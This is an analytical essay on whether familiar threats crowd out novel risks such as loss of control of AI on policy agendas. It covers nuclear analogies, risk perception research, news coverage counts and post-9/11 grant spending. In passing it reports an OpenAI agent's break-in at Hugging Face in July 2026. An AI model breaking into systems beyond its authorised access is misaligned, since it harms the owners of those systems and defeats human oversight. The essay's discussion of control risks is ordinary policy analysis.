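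President Johnson's advisers often compared Vietnam with the Korean War. The comparison suggested that a communist north was invading its neighbour, that American troops could save the south, and that attacking the north too hard might bring in China. George Ball, a senior State Department official, instead compared Vietnam with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, which suggested that the Americans would lose too, but Johnson sent the troops.

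A novel threat has no past cases of its own, so whoever compares it to a familiar event can largely shape how officials first think about it, as people did by warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Officials may then notice the features that fit the analogy and miss the ones that don't.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), people often disagree about AI policy because they disagree about what AI resembles. The report describes three broad views.

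| View of AI | What its holders compare AI with | Who acts | Main worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhyped | Cryptocurrencies, earlier AI booms | People and institutions | Wasted investment, fraud, systems that don't work |
| A powerful but normal technology | Steam, electricity | People and institutions, often working with AI | Unreliable systems, too much trust in them, uneven adoption |
| A path to autonomous power | Biological evolution, unfamiliar forms of intelligence, pandemics | Increasingly, AI systems themselves | Loss of control, concentration of power |

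The people most worried about losing control of AI often prefer comparisons with evolution or alien minds to comparisons with nuclear weapons. The Federation describes the comparisons they prefer as often outside "conventional policy discourse". The nuclear comparison is common anyway, probably partly because officials know much more about arms control than about alien minds.

### AI and nuclear weapons

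*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) calls the comparison between AI and nuclear technology "particularly prevalent and influential". Part of its appeal is that it conveys the scale of the possible harm. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) bases the comparison on consequences rather than physics, since failures of either technology could be catastrophic and irreversible.

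The comparison also gives officials who accept it a starting point for policy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that rivals can agree on limits, and its inspectors check that countries don't divert uranium or plutonium from power stations to weapons. These materials are hard to make, and so are the advanced chips that companies use in huge numbers to train the strongest AI models. Some researchers have therefore proposed tracking chips in a similar way.

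Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945. The federation prepared *Converging Risks* with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The two organisations held meetings on how AI affects biosecurity, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and the military, and more than 300 people attended the project's workshops.

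The meetings were about familiar threats, but the report also considers AI itself as a possible threat actor. People who hold the attachment view expect loss of control to reach experts on older dangers in this way. However, the funder was already worried about loss of control, so its inclusion may be due more to a policy entrepreneur than to the familiar threats.

Despite its nuclear origins, the Federation of American Scientists doesn't think the old approach will be enough for AI. Its briefing booklet for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways. Nuclear weapons began in government, while private companies build most of the strongest AI systems. Firms, hospitals and armies all use AI, so governments can't treat it simply as a weapon. Some analysts also think that AI systems able to improve themselves might become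 impossible to control. The full report adds that older treaties dealt with systems that had physical limits and were fairly well understood by experts.

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, and the inspections exist partly so that countries can have nuclear power without building bombs. But inspectors can look for a reactor or an enrichment plant. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* points out that AI models "spread cheaply" once developers release their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Keeping track of chips might help a government find a company training a large new model, but not someone who has downloaded an old one.

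The possibility that an AI system might itself act is harder to fit into the nuclear template. The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula common in national security:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The threat is whoever might cause harm, including their intentions and abilities. The vulnerability is a weakness they could exploit, and the consequence is the harm that would follow. The formula works reasonably well for a thief who wants plutonium, because better locks reduce the vulnerability but don't affect whether the thief exists.

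With loss of control, poor oversight could turn an AI system into a threat, so the Federation warns that the boundary between threat and vulnerability may blur. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the vulnerability also halves the threat. Risk then falls to a quarter (½ × ½ = ¼). An analyst who kept the threat fixed, as with the thief, would expect risk to fall only by half, and would undervalue better oversight.

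Defenders of the analogy can reply that putting a threat on the agenda in an imperfect frame is better than leaving it off, and that officials can correct the frame later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds the nuclear precedent useful for its lessons about what won't work for AI. But somebody has to correct the frame in time, and nobody corrected the American hijacking procedures before September 2001.

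### What each view predicts

The two views imply different outcomes after a shock. Suppose a gang of human hackers shuts down a country's hospitals. If familiar threats crowd out novel ones, analysts will move to ransomware, leaving less staff or time for loss of control. If familiar threats bring novel ones in, loss of control should get more attention, because officials will be asking what else could attack their computers and advocates will have a cybersecurity bill they can try to add it to. Some surveys have found that attention to one risk raises attention to others, but surveys of people's worries don't measure how agencies assign their analysts.

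The attachment view also predicts that the first rules on loss of control will appear in laws written for familiar threats, with existing agencies in charge. The displacement view gives no particular reason to expect this, and suggests that rules will come late, after advocates have built support for them separately. Britain's use of cyber law for loss of control fits the attachment view, though California's Senate Bill 53 fits it less well because it is a law about AI.

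Anyone testing these predictions would need to specify beforehand which threats are related. Otherwise, if a shock to one threat didn't raise attention to another, a supporter of the attachment view could say the two weren't related. The shock also has to involve only the familiar threat. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was both a cyber problem and a warning about loss of control, so a rise in attention to loss of control afterwards doesn't favour either view.

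Whether a researcher finds crowding out can also depend on the period studied. An agency might take analysts off loss of control for a month after an attack, then hire several more to work on it the following year. A researcher would find crowding out in the first month but might find crowding in over the whole period.

Even if the attachment view is right, gradual loss of control is unlikely to reach the agenda this way. An AI agent that breaks into a server looks enough like a hacker for a cyber agency to take an interest. A slow loss of human autonomy involves no break-in or weapon, so it has no obvious familiar threat to attach to.

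## The case that novel threats are not unfairly neglected

A government that spends more on anthrax than on rogue AI may be spending its money well. People have attempted biological attacks before, so officials have records to work from, and vaccines and laboratory controls already exist. On this view, familiar threats deserve their higher priority. A separate argument is that novelty attracts concern, so a strange new danger tends to get more attention than it deserves.

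These arguments need different evidence. Finding out whether familiar threats deserve their rank requires comparing risks and remedies. Psychologists and media researchers have measured what people worry about, which is the evidence needed to tell whether novelty attracts concern.

### What a programme prevents

Suppose an agency can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. One targets a familiar disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year, and would cut that chance by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points.

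The novel disaster would do just as much harm, but its remedies are less developed, and the best programme on offer would cut the risk by a tenth. That programme matches the familiar one only if the novel disaster has at least a 2% chance of happening each year, since a tenth of 2% is 0.2 points. If the programme would cut the risk by only a fiftieth, the chance has to be at least 10%. In general:

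Benefit = yearly probability × share of the risk removed × harm

| Share of the novel risk removed | Yearly risk needed to break even | The same risk over ten years | Yearly risk needed if the novel disaster is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 2% | 18% | 0.2% |
| A fiftieth | 10% | 65% | 1% |

An official who thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI in the next ten years expects roughly a 1% chance each year. If the best AI programme cuts that risk by a fiftieth, it prevents a tenth as much as the familiar biosecurity programme does. The official could be very worried about AI and still be right to fund biosecurity, provided the two threats would do equal harm.

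Familiar threats also have agreed measures, so an agency can see when a scheme isn't working and move the money elsewhere. For a novel threat, the "tenth" or "fiftieth" in the table may be a guess that nobody can check for years.

However, the estimates for familiar threats are less certain than they appear in the example. Records of small attacks like the anthrax letters are little help in estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions. Officials are guessing at the chance of the worst disasters, whether the threat is familiar or novel, and the main advantage of a familiar threat is that they know more about what to do.

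People worried about loss of control can reply that this advantage partly reflects past neglect. If governments have paid for decades of work on vaccines and almost none on controlling AI systems, they will know more about vaccines. An agency that funds only proven remedies will never find out whether the unproven ones work.

Early research can therefore be worth paying for even if it prevents nothing at first. Its benefit is what economists call the value of information, which is how much a finding improves later decisions. Suppose the novel disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and existing measures do almost nothing about it. The agency could spend the first year's money on research that has a one-in-four chance of finding a measure that cuts the annual risk by a quarter, or 0.5 percentage points. If the research fails, the agency goes back to the familiar programme.

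Over ten years, the familiar programme alone would give a total reduction of 2 points (ten years at 0.2). Doing the research first would give 4.5 points if it works (nine years at 0.5) and 1.8 if it fails (nine years at 0.2), for an average of about 2.5. The research would be worth doing even if its chance of success were 8%.

This is a good argument for a research team, but a much weaker one for a large operational programme. It also depends on an estimate of the chance of success, which is hard to make for a problem few people have studied. And neglect is only part of the reason so little is known about such problems, since nobody could have tested ways of controlling capable AI agents before those agents existed.

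### How small a risk is worth attention

The break-even figures assume equal harm, which many people worried about AI would reject. The probability needed falls as the harm grows, as the last column of the table shows. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

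Price borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for possible heart attacks who aren't having one, because missing a real one is so dangerous. A criminal court does roughly the opposite and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Both accept more of one kind of error to avoid the other. Price thinks warnings of extinction should be treated this way too, with the burden of proof falling much more heavily on people who want to set them aside.

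One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that the rubber O-ring seals could fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the disaster, found that NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

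Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to how much risk from AI is acceptable. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. Price calls this a very crude upper bound on the risk we might accept from an AI that threatened the whole species.

The comparison is loose because the airline figure is for a single flight. Airlines fly so often that a few serious accidents still happen each year, whereas even one extinction would be unacceptable. The acceptable risk from AI may therefore need to be lower still, though it is unclear whether the limit should apply to each year, each AI model or the technology as a whole.

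Price answers two objections. The first is that the *Challenger* engineers had evidence for their estimates, while estimates of AI catastrophe rest on little evidence. Price regards this as a difference of degree, since the engineers had no large trials either, and people managing risks often have to use rough expert judgements. The second, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block any project by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

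I think the reply to the second objection leans heavily on the reply to the first.

 If experts' estimates are little better than guesses, it doesn't help much that the guesses are large.

Even if Price is right that institutions should not dismiss loss of control, the rule doesn't determine how many people should work on it. An engineered pandemic would meet the same standard, so an agency would still have to ask what its money would prevent. Price's argument is strongest against an institution that devotes nothing to loss of control.

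### Dread and the unknown

Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide to why some risks scare people more than others, attributes widespread fear of new technologies to uncertainty. If that is right, a structurally novel threat should have an advantage over a familiar one such as anthrax in attracting attention.

The best-known evidence comes from a study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, published in 1978. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, according to Fox-Glassman and Weber's *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). They considered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some judged how beneficial each was to society, and others judged how likely it was to kill people. Both groups gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Everyone then said how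 much safer each item needed to be, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable, and rated it on nine seven-point scales.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. These are the average ratings for three of the 30 items.

| Scale (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | Handguns | Food colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.4 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
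| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Common to dreaded | 5.3 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | 5.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| **Perceived risk (lowest item = 10)** | **64** | **77** | **17** |

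Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For example, people who think a risk is new also tend to think that those exposed to it don't understand it. Both research teams used factor analysis, a statistical method that condenses related ratings into a few underlying factors, and both found two. The "unknown" factor covers risks that are new, delayed and poorly understood. The "dread" factor covers risks that feel catastrophic, fatal and, in the later study, uncontrollable.

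Dread matters more for policy. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review of this research, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein call dread the most important factor. They report that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier ordinary people think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it.

In the 2013 study, the more unknown a hazard was, the lower its perceived risk. The score fell by about 4.5 points with each step up the unknown factor and rose by about 4.4 with each step up the dread factor. For example, people thought the risks of food colouring were fairly new and poorly understood, but they hardly worried about it.

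When Fox-Glassman and Weber looked at the nine scales separately, however, a hazard that people rated one point newer had a perceived risk about 14 points higher, other ratings being equal. A hazard rated one point better known to those exposed also scored about 17 points higher. Since new hazards are usually poorly known, the two effects tend to offset each other, and 30 hazards are too few to separate them reliably.

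Nuclear power became more familiar between the two studies, but this did not make it seem safe. In 1978 it stood out as both dreaded and unknown. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 items on the unknown factor, yet people rated it the second-riskiest item, after handguns, presumably because they still dreaded it.

The two factors have held up fairly well in newer research. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people about 24 hazards, including newer concerns such as global warming and online fake news. They found the same two factors in the averaged ratings but only modest support for them in individuals' answers, so the factors describe a group's opinions better than any one person's.

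Judging by this research, sudden loss of control of AI would probably be a highly dreaded risk, since it would be involuntary, catastrophic and by definition uncontrollable. An engineered plague has most of the same features, so dread gives neither much of an advantage over the other. Gradual loss of control would probably arouse less dread, because it would come slowly and might not kill anyone. These are guesses, since neither the 1978 list nor the 2013 one included AI.

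Novelty may matter more after an accident. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately, but it greatly affected the whole industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that an accident can have a large effect on society, however few people it kills, if people treat it as a sign of future trouble. A small failure of a poorly understood technology could therefore cause more alarm than a deadlier failure of a familiar one.

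The same review gives a reason to doubt that public dread decides what agencies do. When experts judge risk, they seem to focus on how many people something kills in an average year. For a disaster that has never happened, that number is zero. An agency staffed by such experts could easily rank loss of control low even if the public feared it.

### The complaint of 2023

In 2023 several critics argued that a novel threat was already getting too much attention. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and others replied in a statement from the DAIR Institute. They wanted people to focus on concrete, short-term risks instead, according to Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024). Critics of this kind worry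 about lost jobs, political misinformation and unfair or biased AI systems.

The *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" took a similar view. It compared warnings about extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. It also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

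The critics were arguing that the novel threat crowds out familiar ones. This doesn't directly contradict the complaint that weapons displace loss of control, because the critics were concerned about familiar problems other than weapons. A government could neglect biased hiring software because it was worried about extinction, and also neglect loss of control because it was worried about anthrax.

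Price wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* partly in reply to *Nature*. Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since anyone regulating AI will have to deal with both, and accuses the editors of dismissing leading scientists without having comparable expertise. Price concedes that time and money are limited but thinks this is a reason to work on the risks together. That would help where one measure addresses both risks, but not where a minister has time for only one of them.

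The critics were right that important people were discussing extinction. Price notes that people in the White House and Downing Street were discussing it before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But that doesn't show what leaders would otherwise have discussed. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested in experiments whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. The critics' claim about public debate is easier to check, because researchers have counted what the news covers.

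### What the news covers

British headlines from early 2023 give the critics some support. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 newspaper headlines about AI from January to May and sorted them by theme. The largest theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines, or 37%. The sample had about five times as many headlines from May as from January.

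But the "impending danger" category is much broader than extinction. One headline in this group was about robots taking people's jobs, the sort of harm the critics wanted newspapers to cover. Another quoted Elon Musk warning of "annihilation". Headlines are also meant to attract readers, so they may be more dramatic than the articles beneath them.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a similar rise in vague alarm. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, news stories used the language of warning much more and referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what these were. A reader could take such a phrase to mean biased software or the end of the world.

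Worry about losing control of AI predates ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Journalists also use familiar dangers to explain those of AI. A study described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that all three newspapers it covered commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts.

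Studies that count specific risks in whole articles give the critics much less support. The largest, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to pick out negative effects of AI in English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It sorted each of the remaining 16,312 articles into one or more of six categories.

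| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Relying too much on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, instructions for chemical or biological weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI |
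| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

Societal harms appeared in about seven times as many articles as existential ones. If the press strongly preferred novel catastrophes, we would expect something closer to the reverse. The press didn't favour CBRN weapons either, since they were only part of a small content safety category.

The figures are approximate. Paywalls and missing pages limited Allaham and colleagues to about a quarter of the articles they had selected. In a check against 1,060 human-labelled examples, GPT-4o put about 15% into a wrong and irrelevant category. The researchers also counted a warning about losing control of the financial system as a societal risk, so the existential category misses some concerns about loss of control. Still, errors of this size are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

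Swedish opinion pages show a similar pattern. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI. Three researchers judged whether risk was central to each article's argument. The main concern was a short-term risk in 31 articles and a long-term or hypothetical one in 11. The other 32 weren't mainly about risk. After ChatGPT appeared, articles on short-term risks increased more than those on long-term risks.

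A few people wrote much of the material on long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles that focused on it, while none of the 14 articles by politicians or the 15 by computer scientists had that focus. One of the researchers had co-written an article in the sample, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so a colleague classified it.

The studies contradict the impression that speculative catastrophe dominated the news, but neither can rule out that discussing it drew attention away from present harms. Coverage of those harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a topic that appears in 7% of articles could still take up far more than 7% of a prime minister's time.

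News coverage also varied by politics and by the form of the threat. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied a different set of categories to 12,385 articles from six countries, collected in the same way and over the same period. Misuse appeared in 31% to 39% of the articles from each country. Much of this coverage was about disinformation and political manipulation. Very few articles in left-leaning American outlets mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

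AI system failures came up in 20% of the American articles, but this category included both ordinary unreliability and catastrophe. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones about mass harm or losing control of civilisation. The least-covered category, at 9.3% of all articles, was closest to gradual loss of control. It included the loss of human agency, but also more ordinary worries, such as doctors accepting an AI system's advice without checking it.

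## Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another

Familiar threats can push novel ones aside only if attention is scarce, so that more attention to one danger means less for others. Attention might instead spread from one danger to another, which would let familiar threats bring novel ones onto the agenda. Researchers have tested both ideas, though mostly on the public and mostly on concern about climate change.

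### A limited supply of worry

The best-known version of the scarcity idea is the "finite pool of worry", which the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) described in a paper on why global warming didn't frighten people. Weber argued that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one risk, they become less worried about others. Weber warned that frightening people about the climate might therefore lead them to neglect other dangers.

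Weber cited a 1991 paper by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who proposed that people have limited emotional resources, which recover over time. That would explain why people generally prefer to spread emotional events out. But this preference is at most weak evidence that fear of one danger reduces fear of another.

Hansen and colleagues came closer in an experiment with Argentine farmers, published in 2004. The farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios, and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the climate, and the prices of their supplies and crops. The second scenario included a forecast of bad weather. Farmers then worried more about the climate but less about politics, although nothing political had changed. In both scenarios, the farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47).

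### Competing for the news

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, made a similar claim about attention. Zhu, a communication researcher, called agenda-setting a zero-sum game, in which one issue can rise only if another falls. Like Hilgartner and Bosk, Zhu started from the limited room in newspapers, legislatures and people's minds, but turned the idea into an equation:

Change in concern about an issue = b × (news about it × concern about other issues) − c × (news about other issues × concern about it)

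The first part is the concern that the issue gains from other issues, and the second is the concern that it loses to them. The numbers b and c measure how strongly news moves people. News about a war can draw concern only from people who are not already preoccupied with the war, so Zhu multiplied news by concern.

Zhu tested the equation on three issues in the United States between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and a recession. Zhu counted 48 weeks of stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening news, and compared the counts with 16 polls on the most important problem facing the country.

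The deficit and the war competed for public concern, as Zhu expected. Deficit news drew people's concern away from the war around the time of a government shutdown in October 1990, and war news drew it back as the fighting approached. But news about either one made people more concerned about the recession. Zhu thought this was because reporters often speculated about how the deficit and the war would affect the economy.

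Zhu counted four of the six relationships between the issues as competitive, but two of those four, the effects of recession news on concern about the deficit and the war, weren't statistically significant. So the data clearly show competition in two cases and the opposite in two others, which is weak support for a general rule that issues compete.

The poll question also made a finding of competition more likely, because somebody who answered "the deficit" in October and "the war" in January may have been just as worried about the deficit as before. Zhu pointed out that people name no more than four or five issues on average, even when a survey lets them list as many as they like. This suggests that people's attention is limited but can cover more than one danger at a time.

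### Climate change during the pandemic

COVID-19 allowed a better test because it was an enormous new worry that arrived in many countries at about the same time. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United States, Italy and China how worried they were about several threats and how much attention they paid to each. The researchers also measured attention on Twitter and in the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They found the same pattern in a large American sample that they followed over time.

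Sisco, Weber and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

British data support the same conclusion. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into Britain's lockdown. Three of their four measures of how seriously people took climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% said climate change and 33% said COVID-19.

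To measure attention, Evensen and colleagues also searched about 124 million British tweets. They found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. An increase in the total number of tweets could explain the whole fall only if that total had more than doubled.

Large climate protests in Britain between the two surveys, and the government's commitment in that period to net-zero emissions by 2050, might have kept people's concern up. Evensen and colleagues doubted that this offset the effect of COVID-19, since only about 3% of their sample had taken part in the protests or had a relative who did. They suggested instead that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If they are right, a newer concern such as loss of control might be easier to displace than a long-standing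 one.

In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) compare the idea that people have a limited "worry budget" with the idea that worry about one risk increases worry about others ("crowding in"). In April 2020, they randomly assigned 3,203 American internet users to answer ten questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. For 800 of them, the last question was which of six kinds of government-funded research they supported, three on pandemics and three on the climate.

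| | Survey about coronavirus | Survey about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for pandemic research (out of 3) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Average support for climate research (out of 3) | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| People who supported no climate research | 64% | 41% |

Bostrom and colleagues found that people gave more support to whichever threat they had just been thinking about, and took this as evidence for a worry budget. But every group thought about one of the threats before answering, so the questions on coronavirus may have lowered support for climate research, which would be crowding out, or the questions on climate may have raised it, which would not.

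They also found that people who supported more research on one threat tended to support more on the other, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for political views. This is consistent with attention to one threat increasing attention to the other, but it may only reflect some people's support for government research in general.

The war in Ukraine does not seem to have crowded out worry about climate change. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The gap remained after allowing for age, sex and region. However, these people were not surveyed before the invasion, and those who give high answers to one question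 about their troubles may also give high answers to others.

The evidence is mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a Norwegian study that found concern about the climate fell slightly during the pandemic, and an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies.

### Worries as predators and prey

Perhaps only some worries push others aside. In *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, Marasco and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. They used the Eurobarometer, a regular EU survey in which about 1,000 people in each country name the two most important issues they personally face.

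Marasco and colleagues borrowed a model that ecologists use to describe how species affect each other's numbers. They treated each worry as a species and its share of the answers as its population. Two species may compete for food, so each does worse when the other does well. They may also help each other. Or one may eat the other. For example, more rabbits mean more foxes, but more foxes mean fewer rabbits.

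About 36% of the relationships the researchers found between worries were predator-prey relationships, in which growth in one worry reduced the other, while growth in the other increased the first. Growing worry about the economy reduced worry about the environment 61% of the time, whereas growing worry about the environment increased worry about the economy 62% of the time. The researchers arranged the worries in a pyramid, with the economy and then personal safety at the bottom, because these most often reduced other worries, and the environment at the top.

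This would help the displacement view, since a vague, distant danger is more like the environment than like household bills. But the method makes the result hard to rely on. People could name only two issues, so naming one left less room for others. The model also uses the rate at which each worry gains or loses answers, and the direction of that change largely determines the worry's relationship with all the others at that moment. The result describes how the answers moved together but can't show that one worry caused another to shrink.

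### Reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing the 2023 complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. The experiments included 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results later.

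One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

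The headlines about extinction made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms. The figures in brackets are p-values adjusted for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
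|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Not measured | Not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the next study. The only significant result was a small increase in concern. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

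Five headlines are limited exposure, however. Participants could also rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose which ones to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

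The experiments also tested whether a novel threat distracts people from familiar ones, but they don't show whether reading about AI-assisted bioweapons would make people less worried about losing control of AI.

### Hurricanes after 11 September

Changes in spending are easier to trace than changes in attention because governments publish their budgets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government paid state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years to prepare police, fire crews and other first responders, mainly for terrorism. Hurricanes and floods were the familiar threat, since the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had long experience with them and an established law set out how states could ask for help.

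Shortly before Hurricane Katrina, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the grants in *Homeland Security* (2005). They found that the main grant programme for states grew from about $109 million in 2001 to almost $1.1 billion in 2005, while a programme for cities at high risk of attack grew from $21 million to $885 million. Grants for disasters of every kind also rose substantially, but more slowly. Preparation for all hazards was therefore not crowded out up to 2005, because its funding grew even as its share of the grants fell.

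The administration's proposal for 2006 looked more like crowding out.

| Grants for first responders | 2005 | Proposed for 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on terrorism | $2.4 billion | $2.6 billion | +8% |
| For all hazards | $960 million | $720 million | −25% |
| Part of the all-hazards money that went to fire departments | $715 million | $500 million | −30% |
| All-hazards share of the total | 29% | 22% | |

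Planning also focused mainly on terrorism. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 emergency scenarios for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to plan around, and 12 were terrorist attacks. GAO asked first responders whether they agreed that DHS's training, exercises and grants covered all hazards, and 31 of the 39 departments that answered disagreed. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face a hurricane, flood or wildfire than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. GAO hadn't chosen the departments at random, so others may have felt differently.

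Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. FEMA had by then become part of the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Brown, who ran FEMA, later told Senate investigators that the agency had been short of money and staff. According to *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate's report on the disaster, he had repeatedly warned senior White House officials that FEMA couldn't respond adequately to a catastrophe. Brown had resigned over the response and had a motive to blame others, but emergency managers on the Gulf coast also complained that FEMA had lost experienced staff and its responsibility for preparedness.

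Some of the terrorism money probably helped with hurricanes too. GAO found that 30 of the 36 abilities the department wanted first responders to have, such as search and rescue, were useful in both terrorist attacks and natural disasters. Local officials looked for equipment they could use for both, partly to stop it "rotting on the shelf". The two differed mostly in prevention, because intelligence work can stop a terrorist attack but not a storm. How much spending on one threat helps with another depends on how far their needs overlap, and a vaccine stockpile is of little use to a team that studies rogue AI.

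### Familiar or recent?

Hurricanes were a familiar threat with a long history of disasters, and there were laws, experts and an agency to deal with them. They still lost their share of the grants to terrorism, which had recently killed nearly 3,000 people. Familiarity was not enough to protect their place on the agenda. Recency and vividness seem to have counted for more, at least for a few years.

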